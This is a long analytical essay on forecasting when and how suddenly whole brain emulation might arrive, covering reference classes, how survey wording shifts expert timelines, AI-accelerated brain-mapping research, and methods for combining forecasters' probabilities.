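A reference class is more trustworthy if someone chose its members without knowing how they turned out. By this standard, the Wikipedia list does better than AI Impacts' trends, and both do better than Hanson's transitions. However, the list includes technologies that have little in common with emulation, and its author judged many of them from a single encyclopedia article.

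A good class should also predict its own members. This one would have correctly predicted that growth would speed up enormously after farming, but not when. Suppose an economist in the farming era had known only about the change from hunting to farming. The hunting economy had doubled nine times before farming replaced it, so the economist would have expected farming to last nine doublings too. It lasted seven, so the prediction would have been two doublings, or about 1,800 years, too late. Farming had sped up growth about 250-fold, and another speed-up of that size would have meant an industrial economy that doubled every 3.6 years rather than the actual 15.

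A past event is a better guide if it shares causes with brain emulation than if it only looks similar. Crossing the Atlantic looks nothing like copying a brain, but in both cases one quality can improve unnoticed while another prevents success. To estimate the chance of a hardware overhang, a forecaster could collect other technologies that were delayed by a missing part, including those where the delay did not lead to a sudden jump in progress.

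Forecasters may need different reference classes for different parts of emulation. Computing has a long record of prices, and forecasts of scanning can draw on other large measurement projects. Modelling is harder to forecast, and Sandberg expects the right reference class for it to become apparent too late to be useful. The genome project is a good guide if the remaining work turns out to be measuring thousands of cell types, but the breaking of a cipher is a better one if progress depends on discovering one unknown mechanism. Sandberg suggests dividing the problem into smaller parts, some of which may have clearer precedents.

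Emulations of other animals would be the best reference class, but it has no accepted members yet. Suppose researchers eventually emulate five species. If all five emulations went from useless to working at once, Laplace's rule would give the next species an 86% chance of doing the same. If all five improved gradually, the chance of a sudden jump for the next species would be 14%. On the neuroscientists' median dates, the first two members would be the worm in 2045 and the mouse in 2065.

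## How does the wording of the question change the answer?

The neuroscientists gave dates of 2045 for a worm and 2065 for a mouse. With the same beliefs about brains, they could have given dates decades earlier or later if they had been asked a slightly different question.

### "If it ever arrives"

Sandberg gives emulation a 50% chance of arriving by 2064 "if it ever arrives". Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked for the years by which emulations "will have existed" and let participants answer "never". The same belief can produce different medians under these two wordings.

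Suppose Farid thinks that if human emulation ever arrives, the date is equally likely to fall anywhere between 2050 and 2150. His answer to Sandberg's kind of question is 2100. But he also thinks there is a 40% chance it will never arrive, so only 60% of his probability is spread over those hundred years. His probability that emulation has arrived reaches 50% in 2133, after five sixths of the period (0.5/0.6 = 83%).

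| Farid's chance of "never" | Year he is 50% confident | Year he is 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2100 | 2140 |
| 5% | 2103 | 2145 |
| 20% | 2113 | Never |
| 40% | 2133 | Never |
| 60% | Never | Never |

A forecaster who sees more than a 10% chance that emulation never arrives cannot give a date by which it is 90% likely. In the neuroscientists' survey, the median 90% date for a human was 2200, so at least half of the participants who answered consistently left no more than 10% for "never". Only about one in ten gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever being achieved. Given the group's doubts about whether emulation is possible even in theory, many participants may have answered Sandberg's question instead of the one they were asked.

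Counting "never" as an answer also makes a group's median later. If four of ten people answer "never" and the others answer 2065, 2075, 2085, 2095, 2125 and 2150, the median of all ten is about 2137. An analyst who excluded the four "never" answers as unusable would report 2090.

Counting the runs that never reach emulation moves the median date in Sandberg's main simulation from 2064 to about 2072. With the older price data, more than half of the runs never reach emulation, so there is no median date.

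Asking "whether" and "when" separately is safer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms skilled professionals at almost all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they did, the median date was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who gave those answers would reach an overall chance of 50% in about 2057.

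Some conditions are easy to miss because they appear only in the rules for settling a question. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that emulation would be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. If neither emulation nor any other route succeeds before 2060, Metaculus will settle the question as "ambiguous". The 1% therefore applies only to futures in which some route succeeds before then.

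### Eleven dates to choose from

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues told participants to round each answer to the nearest date on a list. The list went up in tens from 2025 to 2095, then jumped to 2125, 2150 and 2200. Anyone whose real answer lay between 2110 and 2137 should have picked 2125. Rounding keeps answers in the same order, so the human median of 2125 means that the unrounded median was in that range. Likewise, the mouse median of 2065 means an unrounded median between 2060 and 2070. The reported gap between the two medians is 60 years, but the unrounded gap could be anything from 40 to 77.

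If the list had offered 2100, 2150 and 2200 instead, a real median of 2120 would have rounded to 2100, and one of 2130 to 2150.

The list's last date, 2200, also limited the answers. A participant who was 90% confident of human emulation by 2300 had to choose between 2200, a century too early, and "never". Eight of the eleven dates fall in this century, which participants with no firm opinion may have taken as a sign of what the researchers considered reasonable. Giving half of the participants a list that ran to 2500 would show how much the choice of dates affects the answers.

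### Which emulation?

In written comments, some of the neuroscientists said it was unclear what counts as an emulation, although the survey had defined the term. The same machine could count as an emulation under one definition but not another. The Metaculus question on the first route requires an emulated human that is "viable (functioning, lasting, sane, etc.)". A prediction-market question, *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed*, requires a scan that captures at least 90% of the brain's synapses, neurons and glial cells, and a computer version that preserves memory and personality. A sane, stable emulation assembled from many people's data might meet the Metaculus requirement but not the market's, because it would preserve nobody's memories. A faithful copy of one person that broke down after an hour might meet only the market's requirements.

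The date also depends on whether the question requires emulations to be cheaper than human workers. In June 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the price of the first emulation was $5,306 per hour of experience, with a middle range from $90 to $236,000. If a worker costs $50 an hour and the price of emulation halves every two years, emulations become cheaper than workers about 13 years after the first one at the median price, 24 years at the top of the range, and less than two at the bottom. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows a running cost of up to five times that of human labour. Applying the same limit to emulation would reduce the 13 years to about nine.

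Suppose a laboratory runs a model of a human brain in 2060, but it produces only the slow waves of deep sleep. In 2075, an emulation passes an agreed test of memory and conversation, at the median price. In 2088, emulations become cheaper than human workers. Three forecasters who foresaw all of this could answer "When will a human brain be emulated?" with dates up to 28 years apart, depending on which event each counted as emulation.

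### Asking for a year or for a chance

Nobody has run an experiment on the wording of emulation questions, but AI Impacts has run such experiments for years in its surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports answers from 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023. A randomly chosen half estimated the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it within set numbers of years. Someone with settled beliefs would give answers that fit the same probability curve under either wording.

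The two halves described different curves. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the 50% point was 17 years away among those who named years and 34 years away among those who named chances. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers. These are the medians:

| Milestone | Asked for a number of years | Asked for a chance |
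|---|---|---|
| Every task | 50% in 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

The researchers' answers, as a group, were inconsistent even about ordinary jobs. When asked when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to replace shop assistants, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. When asked for the chance that machines could do this by 2043, only about half said 50% or more, though the two shares should have been nearly equal.

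One possible reason is that "In how many years will the chance reach 50%?" can only be answered with a number of years by assuming it will. When the question gives a fixed year, doubtful respondents can answer 0%, and many did. The median answer for the chance of automating every occupation within ten years was 0%.

The neuroscientists' survey asked respondents to name years, which produced earlier dates than the other form of the question in the AI surveys. If the other form doubled the wait, as it did for AI, the median date for human emulation would move from 2125 to about 2225. There is no evidence that the effect would be the same size for neuroscientists, but a survey that used both forms could measure it.

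Estimates of small probabilities may be even less stable. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys describes a 2023 study in which Karger and colleagues told participants about other unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Participants' estimates of the chance of human extinction were nearly a million times lower than with the usual wording. AI Impacts knows of no other study that has found this effect, and doubts that it is widespread. Still, the chance of human emulation by 2040, which Sandberg's simulation puts at 2.4%, is small enough for the format to matter.

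### Every task or every occupation

Describing nearly the same event in two ways has an even larger effect. AI Impacts asks some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asks others the same question about every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation. The latest survey collected its answers in December 2024 and appeared in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the survey analysed answers from 1,580 researchers, and the date for occupations was 56 years later than the date for tasks.

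| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questionnaires. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Before researchers estimated when every occupation would be automated, they had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may well lead people to give a later date.

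The assumption about disruption works like Farid's "never", and by the same arithmetic, something besides disruption must delay the early dates for occupations. In Adamczewski's recalculation of the 2023 results, the chance for tasks reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. The chance for occupations reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110. Disruption alone could explain the 2110 figures if researchers saw about a 37% chance of a disaster that ended progress for good, because 63% of 80% is about 50%. But the chance for occupations would then reach 20% in about 2037, not 2051.

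Some researchers may also have misread the question. Both versions told them to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone adopts it, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by people who study such forecasts, describes the date for occupations as one that requires "economic deployment". A researcher hurrying through a questionnaire could make the same mistake.

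Articles that report a date from these surveys usually give only the earlier one. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found that seven gave at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the date for tasks. To address this, Adamczewski pools both sets of answers, which gives a median of 2073. Pooling prevents people from choosing the date they like, but it also hides the most useful finding, that many researchers had no stable opinion for the survey to measure. Neuroscientists have probably thought even less about the date of human emulation than AI researchers have about automation.

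### Sixty years between medians

The survey's median dates for emulating a mouse and a human are 60 years apart, but most participants could still have expected a much shorter gap. The medians show only that at least one participant expected a gap of 60 years or more, and at least one expected a gap of 60 years or less. If every participant had expected a gap shorter than 60 years, the medians would also be less than 60 years apart, and the same reasoning applies to longer gaps.

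Each participant's own gap is better evidence, but subtracting one person's two dates can mislead as well. Greta considers three histories possible:

| What happens | Chance | Mouse | Human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers solve the modelling early | 40% | 2050 | 2055 | 5 years |
| Human brains need a further discovery | 20% | 2065 | 2125 | 60 years |
| Researchers solve the modelling late | 40% | 2120 | 2125 | 5 years |

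Greta is 50% confident of a mouse emulation by 2065 and of a human one by 2125, the same as the median neuroscientist. But she also thinks there is an 80% chance that the human emulation will come only five years after the mouse one. She doesn't know when the modelling will work, but expects that once it works for mice it will soon work for people. Nobody can infer this from her two dates, so a survey has to ask her about the gap itself.

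The difference between two averages equals the average difference, which isn't always true of medians. Greta's average dates are 2081 and 2097, so her average gap is 16 years. But an average can't include an answer of "never", and a few extreme answers can change it greatly. When AI researchers estimated how many years it would take for the automation of every occupation to become 50% likely, their average answer was 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

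### A question that could be settled

"Will emulation arrive suddenly?" can never be settled, because "sudden" can describe function, time, price, one project's lead or public warning. A better question concerns one of these and names its tests:

> Suppose that a mouse emulation passes the maze test before 2100. What is the chance that a human emulation will pass the number test within 2 years of that date? Within 10 years? Within 30 years? Ever?

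For the maze test, researchers would toss coins to choose a correct route for each of two mice through a maze with six left-or-right junctions, then train each mouse to run its route. They would then preserve and scan both brains. Each emulation, placed in a virtual copy of the maze, would have to take its own mouse's route on the first try. Guessing would get both routes right once in 4,096 attempts. For the number test, a volunteer would memorise a random ten-digit number and leave a copy in a sealed envelope. After the volunteer's death, the emulation would have to state the number and hold an hour's conversation. Independent judges would check that the builders had worked from the scan and had not added the answer themselves.

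The tests require the memories of a particular animal or person, so a generic brain model would fail them. The wording also deals with the earlier problems because it states its condition, includes "ever", and covers the gap directly. An organiser could instead ask half of the forecasters how many years it will take for the chance to reach 50%, and report both sets of results. Greta would answer 67% for ten years, not 80%, because the condition rules out her third history, in which the mouse emulation comes in 2120. Someone who expects each larger brain to bring new difficulties might say 5%.

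The length of the gap would still be an incomplete measure of how suddenly emulation arrived. A long gap could have causes unrelated to brains, such as a law against scanning people or a shortage of money for emulating a brain with 1,200 times as many neurons. A short gap would not mean that emulations were cheap or that one laboratory was far ahead.

The answer also wouldn't show what forecasters expect to happen between the two tests. If the gap is 25 years, human emulations could improve steadily throughout, or they could produce only noise for 24 years before one succeeds. To find out which forecasters expect, an organiser could ask how many of 20 listed abilities, such as recognising a face or following a spoken instruction, the best human emulation will have a year before the first one passes. Forecasters who believe in a sharp threshold should answer zero or close to it.

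## What if advanced AI comes first?

Anyone who estimates how long it will take to get from a mouse emulation to a human one has to make an assumption about who will do the research. Older forecasts assumed that people would. Hanson told Scientific American that cheap enough computers, good enough scans and good enough models of brain cells would probably all be achievable within about a century. Sandberg based his scanning times on the Human Genome Project. In his simulation, cheaper computing lets a project afford its hardware sooner but doesn't speed up the scanning or modelling.

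That was sensible in 2014, when people had done the research in every project that could serve as a guide, but it is less sensible now. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. FutureSearch, which tracks when forecasters expect AGI, found that everyone on its list who changed their date between January and April 2026 chose an earlier one. Much of emulation research is also software work, although growing neurons and slicing brains are not.

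### Which will come first?

In October 2025, 434 forecasters on Metaculus gave emulation a 1% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. A similar Metaculus question, about whether mind uploading will happen before AGI, also stood at 1%.

That is surprisingly low given the site's forecast for emulation, which includes a 25% chance of arrival by January 2042. If the dates of AI and emulation were unrelated, forecasters would have to be at least 96% sure of human-level AI by 2042, because a 4% chance of no AI times a 25% chance of emulation is already 1%. They may be that sure, or they may expect early emulation mainly in futures where AI has done the research. Different people answered the two questions, so the totals don't show which explanation is right.

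Hanson disagrees with these forecasters. According to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI*, he still believed in 2024 that emulations would arrive before other forms of cheap AGI. He has a bet with Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, on whether emulations will come before "de novo" AGI, meaning AGI not copied from a brain. In *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, Barnett asked Metaculus users who would win. By autumn 2024, 71 users had answered, and their combined forecast was a 3% chance that Hanson would win.

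Hanson published the full terms of a separate bet with Joshua Fox. They will settle it when non-biological minds of at least human level routinely control more computing power than ordinary people do, counting people's brains as computing power. If emulation-based minds control more of that power than other AI does, Fox pays Hanson the value at that time of $3,000 invested in funds like the S&P 500 on the day of the bet. Otherwise Hanson pays Fox that amount. If the winner is a hybrid, they will ask whether it is closer to a copy of the specific cell connections in one person's brain or to a general algorithm of the kind that AI journals publish. The bet is void if the terms no longer make much sense, for instance because nobody can tell which devices control which.

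A bettor should accept even odds only if he thinks he has at least a 50% chance of winning. If Hanson's true chance were 3%, he would lose an average of $2,820 for every $3,000 he bet.

The Fox bet could end long before most neuroscientists expect a human emulation. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the world's 8.2 billion brains perform about 200 times as many as the 40 million H100-equivalent chips projected in one forecast for the end of 2026. The chips would catch up around 2032 if their number kept growing 2.5-fold each year. The comparison is crude because the bet uses a different unit for operations and requires AI to control the chips.

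Human-level AI may arrive decades before it becomes dominant, which would make Hanson's scenario more likely than the 1% suggests. Metaculus' *When will the US labor force participation rate fall below 10%* has a median of March 2072, with a middle range from August 2043 to 2197. The median is less than two years before the site's median date for emulation. If human-level AI arrives soon but takes until the 2070s to replace most workers, emulations might still compete for the work.

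Hanson mainly argues that complex systems full of detailed adaptations, such as bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes, are very hard to redesign from scratch. He considers the human mind one of the most intricate of these systems, and the world economy has adapted to it in turn. A brain emulation, which inherits all that detail, should therefore outcompete a machine whose makers have to reinvent it. Language models weaken this argument because they have learned much of the same detail from human writing, without anyone copying a brain.

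In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson argues that a single team is unlikely to invent AGI in one enormous leap, and that without such a leap, plenty of tasks should remain for emulations whenever they appear. But gradual progress can also leave few tasks for emulations. If AI took over 2% of the remaining tasks each year from 2026, 39% would be left by late 2073. At 10% a year, less than 1% would be left.

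Much of this disagreement is about AI, not brains. Hanson's interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution includes a segment on full human-level AI arriving in the next 60 to 90 years. On that schedule, emulation could come first even if it took until 2073. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he was interested in seeing examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, because such examples could change his view of intelligence.

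### How quickly could AI finish the job?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that human brain emulation is decades away without AGI, but expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. It estimates that emulation would then probably take over a year, or about six months at the very optimistic end, if a superintelligent AI did all the work that doesn't depend on physical processes. The author used the AI model Claude for many of the calculations and calls them rough.

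The analysis separates scanning from modelling, then divides modelling by timescale. Over milliseconds, a neuron responds to its inputs. Over seconds, its synapses briefly strengthen or weaken. Over minutes and hours, the synapses undergo longer-lasting changes, and over days and weeks, connections form and disappear. The slower the process, the less well researchers understand it. Most current models leave out the slow changes, so at best they could behave plausibly for seconds or minutes without learning anything. If researchers learn to model the fast processes first, the earliest human emulation might hold a short conversation and remember none of it. The threshold argument rules out this kind of partial success.

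The author expects the fast rules to tolerate errors, because people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. The slow rules look more delicate, since antidepressants, benzodiazepines and lack of sleep all affect emotion or memory. An emulation with slightly wrong slow rules might resemble someone who had taken a drug for years. It is doubtful that the fast rules tolerate errors, though, since propofol acts on them.

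To learn the slow rules, researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and then destroy them to measure what had changed. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many are necessary. AI could choose more informative experiments, but each batch of neurons still needs one to three months to mature. Researchers would need at least two batches, one to derive the rules and one to check them. Simulating the molecules instead would avoid most of the waiting, but a simulated measurement currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. AI might find far cheaper algorithms.

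Scanning has its own delays. Chemical preparation takes several weeks, however much equipment a laboratory has. Imaging a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 light microscopes of a kind nobody has built yet, and doing it in three months would take 64,000. Factories make a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. The author considers building 16,000 a modest industrial project, limited mainly by the supply of parts, and assumes it can proceed alongside other work. But 64,000 would take about two centuries to make at the present rate, and the fastest schedule would need them within about half a year, so the six-month estimate is hard to believe even if AI designs the factories.

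The author also doubts that emulations would matter much once they existed. Each would need about 20,000 H100 chips, so 1% of the chips expected to exist at the end of 2026 could run only about 20 emulations. The same 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Software might greatly reduce the computing an emulation needs. By one estimate, matching the brain's cognitive work takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, which a single H100 could supply for about $2 an hour. The author thinks it might be feasible to compress an emulation's next few seconds of behaviour into a small network, but is much less confident about compressing its development over months or years.

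The main exception is if countries pause AI development for safety and want copies of trusted people in the meantime. The author gives a 1% chance that emulations would be useful for this and that countries would agree to a pause. The pause would also have to last until emulation is ready. If emulation takes 12 months and the pause is equally likely to collapse in any month, with an average life of 12 months, it has a 37% chance of lasting long enough.

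### What AI already does in brain mapping

AI already traces most of each neuron in a brain map, but it makes two kinds of mistakes, breaking one neuron into pieces or joining two together. People correct these by scrolling through the images. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons writes that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron.

Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, automates much of the checking. Its neural network, trained on thousands of human-verified neurons, scores whether two fragments, if joined, would have the curves, branches and proportions of a real neuron. Schons credits it with reducing human proofreading about 80-fold. At 40 hours a neuron, checking a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would take 1.4 million person-years. An 80-fold reduction would bring that down to 17,500, which is still far too many for the few hundred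 people in the field.

The total cost falls by less than 80-fold because AI speeds up only proofreading. At the midpoints of the Wellcome Trust's estimates, the combined cost of proofreading and imaging a mouse brain falls about 34-fold. Proofreading then makes up 41% of the cost instead of 98%, so even flawless software could cut the remaining cost by at most 41%.

Mapping a human brain would need much better software. Experts correcting a reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. Cutting that time 80-fold would still leave almost two million person-years of work. The true figure is probably higher, because many long fibres extend beyond such a small sample and the experts didn't have to trace them further.

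Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across the whole process. Dozens of steps depend on earlier ones, many involve handling living or preserved tissue, and people learn that work through years of practice. New findings could also add steps, for example if modellers discover that they need hundreds of molecular labels for each neuron instead of a few.

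### Forty years of research in four

Suppose ordinary research would produce a human emulation in 40 years. Ten of those years go to physical steps, such as growing cells, raising animals, and building and running microscopes, and the other 30 go to analysis, programming and planning. The stage from fly to mouse takes four of the ten years of physical work, and each of the other stages takes two.

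| Milestone | Ordinary research | All work 10 times faster | Only non-physical work faster (100 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly emulation | 8 years | 10 months | 2 years |
| Mouse emulation | 22 years | 2 years 2 months | 6 years |
| Human brain model with realistic sleep rhythms | 32 years | 3 years 2 months | 8 years |
| Working human emulation | 40 years | 4 years | 10 years |

When all the work goes ten times faster, every intermediate step still happens in the same order, but the mouse emulation comes only 22 months before the human one, instead of 18 years. A legislature that needs three years to pass a law could not respond to the mouse emulation before the human one arrived, whereas in 18 years it could have passed six laws in response.

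A short gap between mouse and human emulation would therefore no longer be good evidence of a threshold. Someone who expects steady progress at every stage, but also expects AI to do the research ten times faster, should give a high probability to a human emulation within two years of a mouse one. An organiser could separate these beliefs by asking for one forecast that assumes ordinary research and another that assumes research done by AI.

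If AI speeds up only the non-physical work, the total cannot fall below ten years, however capable the AI is. AI might also reduce the number of experiments, and if better planning halved the physical work, the total would be 5.3 years. Running more experiments at once does not shorten every wait. To check that an emulated mouse forgets a maze as slowly as real mice do over six months, researchers need to observe real mice for six months, even if the emulation runs five times faster and finishes in five weeks.

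Faster research also leaves less time for a hardware overhang to build up. If the price of computing halves every two years, it falls about a millionfold in 40 years but only fourfold in four years. Emulation could therefore arrive much earlier than expected and still be too expensive to affect most jobs for years, unless AI made chips cheaper as quickly as it sped up the research.

### Would brain research help AI first?

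Partial knowledge of the brain might speed up AI long before it produced an emulation. AISafety.info compares this to early flight. An inventor in 1900 who had almost built a working mechanical bird could have used what they learned to build a fixed-wing aeroplane, a much simpler machine. Similarly, researchers who had modelled parts of the brain would probably find it easier to design an AI on similar principles than to copy a whole brain exactly.

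*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* concludes that a project that solved between 5% and 95% of the problem would mostly help AI developers. It adds that using machine learning to fill gaps in the builders' knowledge would make the model more capable without making it much more human. One commenter mostly agreed but made an exception for whole-brain connectomics, and was enthusiastic about some such projects.

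Detailed brain data, however, contributed little to current AI. An appendix to the LessWrong analysis, written mostly by Claude, sorts 20 major innovations in deep learning by how much they drew on neuroscience. Only two drew on it strongly: the idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks of 1989. Five had a weak connection and 13 had none, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The appendix contains guesses that neuroscience will contribute about 3% of future AI progress, and that $100 million for emulation would be about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience spending. Multiplying the two gives 0.2%, which implies that the money would bring advanced AI forward by less than a day for each year left until it arrives.

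Neuroscience's share of AI breakthroughs has been shrinking. The appendix puts it at 20%, on a generous count, over the whole history of AI, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. But it also considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing insight worth five years of AI progress. That averages one year per decade, or 10% instead of 3%, and the same $100 million would then save about two and a half days per year. The estimate still depends on AI needing such an insight, though AI has so far kept improving without one.

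## How is one probability built from these parts, and how far can it be trusted?

A forecaster who wants a single probability of a sudden arrival can split the future by which technology is finished last. One of the three has to be, so the chance of a sudden arrival is:

P(sudden) = P(computing last) × P(sudden if computing is last) + the same product for scanning + the same product for modelling

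Assigning probabilities requires a fixed definition of "sudden". The definition here uses a hypothetical panel of neuroscientists and engineers that publishes a forecast every year. Arrival is sudden if, two years before the first working human emulation, the panel still gives less than a 10% chance of one within five years. This definition measures public warning and leaves out price, the number of copies and one laboratory's lead over another.

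### Working out the answer

In the table, the chances that each technology comes last are from two versions of Sandberg's simulation. The chances of a sudden arrival are illustrative guesses, not anyone's forecast.

| Last technology | Chance of sudden arrival | Share, main version | Product | Share, older price data | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 5% | 56% | 2.8% | 32% | 1.6% |
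| Scanning | 30% | 8% | 2.4% | 17% | 5.1% |
| Modelling | 80% | 35% | 28.0% | 51% | 40.8% |
| Total | | 99% | 33% | 100% | 48% |

The guesses reflect how much warning each case would give. If computing is the last technology to be ready, animal emulations would give a lot of warning. Falling scan prices would give some if scanning is last, and there would be very little if modelling is last.

Both totals assume that emulation arrives at some point. In the main version, 20% of runs never reach it, so the overall chance of a sudden arrival is 27% (0.8 × 33%). With the older data, the conditional forecast is higher, but 51% of runs never reach emulation, so the overall chance is lower, at 23%.

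Sandberg calls the shares "highly model-dependent". He gives none for the version with a plain exponential curve, and reports only that computing generally comes last. If computing came last in 90% of runs, scanning in 2% and modelling in 8%, the total would be 12%. Cheaper chips and larger budgets since 2014 raise the total, because they make computing less likely to be last. If computing came last in 30% of runs, scanning in 25% and modelling in 45%, the total would be 45%.

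A different definition of "sudden" would need new guesses. Suppose it meant that $1 million buys at least 100 emulations as soon as the first one works. In Sandberg's simulation, that cannot happen if computing comes last, because $1 million then buys at most one. The probability in the main version therefore could not exceed the 43% chance (8% + 35%) that scanning or modelling comes last, whatever anyone believed about those two technologies.

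### Which input matters most?

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time, over a range the forecaster finds believable, and records how far the answer moves. The ranges below are illustrative too. When the share for modelling changes, the remainder is still split between computing and scanning in the same proportions as before.

| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Resulting probability |
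|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of sudden arrival if computing is last | 5% | 1–20% | 31–42% |
| Chance of sudden arrival if scanning is last | 30% | 10–60% | 32–36% |
| Chance of sudden arrival if modelling is last | 80% | 20–95% | 12–38% |
| Chance that modelling is last | 35% | 10–70% | 15–58% |

Raising the guess for computing by ten percentage points adds 5.6 points to the answer, because computing comes last in 56% of cases. The same change to the guess for modelling adds 3.5. But the range for the computing guess is narrow, because there are good reasons to think a shortage of computing would give plenty of warning. The arguments about modelling are much less settled.

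The chance that modelling is last affects the final probability most, changing it by 43 percentage points. That chance depends on how long modelling will take, which is the hardest delay to estimate.

Changing one input at a time also understates the uncertainty. The probability is 4% with all four inputs at their low ends and 74% with all four at their high ends.

The ranges assume that people do the research. If AI did it much faster, a human emulation could follow a mouse emulation soon enough to surprise the panel, even if computing came last. A forecaster who therefore raised the guess for computing from 5% to 40% would get an overall probability of 53%.

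### Combining several forecasters

Suppose three forecasters do this calculation with their own inputs and get 2%, 30% and 80%. Their median is 30% and their mean is 37%. Many forecasters prefer a third method, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the three forecasts become odds of 0.02, 0.43 and 4. Multiplying them gives 0.035, and the cube root of that is 0.33. Converting back to a probability (0.33/1.33) gives 25%.

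The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to probabilities near 0% or 100% than the median or the mean. If the first forecaster had said 0.02% instead of 2%, the median would stay at 30% and the mean would barely change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 7%. A single answer of 0% would make it zero. This sensitivity is an advantage if the first forecaster knows something the others don't, and a serious fault if the forecaster was careless.

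*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) argues that the right method depends on why the forecasters differ. The mean is correct when exactly one of several cases applies and nobody knows which. The calculation above is a weighted mean over three such cases, one for each technology that could be last. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a listener who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

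If forecasters have separate evidence, their combined forecast can be more extreme than any individual forecast. Suppose two well-calibrated people both start at 50%, study unrelated evidence and each arrive at 70%. Multiplying their odds gives a combined probability of 84%. If both had read the same paper instead, it would still be 70%. Tammet and colleagues show that the geometric mean of odds is exact for cases in between, such as when each forecaster has separate evidence but overstates its strength by a factor of two. Hanson, Grace and Christiano all reasoned from much the same analogy, so their agreement that emulation could arrive suddenly doesn't justify multiplying their odds.

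The choice between the mean and the median often matters little. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares ways of combining ten forecasts made by an AI system. The mean had an error score of 0.1140 and the median 0.1138. The difference can be larger when people disagree. In the forecasting-tournament data examined in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), the median generally beat the mean, because outliers affect the median less.

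None of these methods works well when opinions form two groups. If five forecasters say 5% and five say 85%, the mean and the median are both 45%, which none of them believes. The median is also unstable, since an eleventh forecaster would move it to 5% by joining the first group or to 85% by joining the second. The neuroscientists' answers about decoding memories from a preserved brain split into two groups like this. Reporting both groups and finding out which input they disagree about is more informative.

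Averaging the inputs instead of the answers can go wrong too. Hana thinks modelling has a 20% chance of being last, and that arrival would then have a 90% chance of being sudden. Ivan gives 80% and 30%. If we leave out the other two technologies, Hana's answer is 18% and Ivan's is 24%. But their inputs average 50% and 60%, and multiplying those averages gives 30%, higher than either answer.

### Have long-range technology forecasts come true?

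Studies of old forecasts have reached very different results, partly because they define success differently. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. One of the five sources for these forecasts was a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged how far each forecast had come true, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1.

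That is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. A forecast counted as true if the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even as a tested prototype, so it could score full marks even if the technology had arrived ten years earlier than predicted. Kott and Perconti also left out vague statements. They did not count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict, and a sudden emulation might be one of these.

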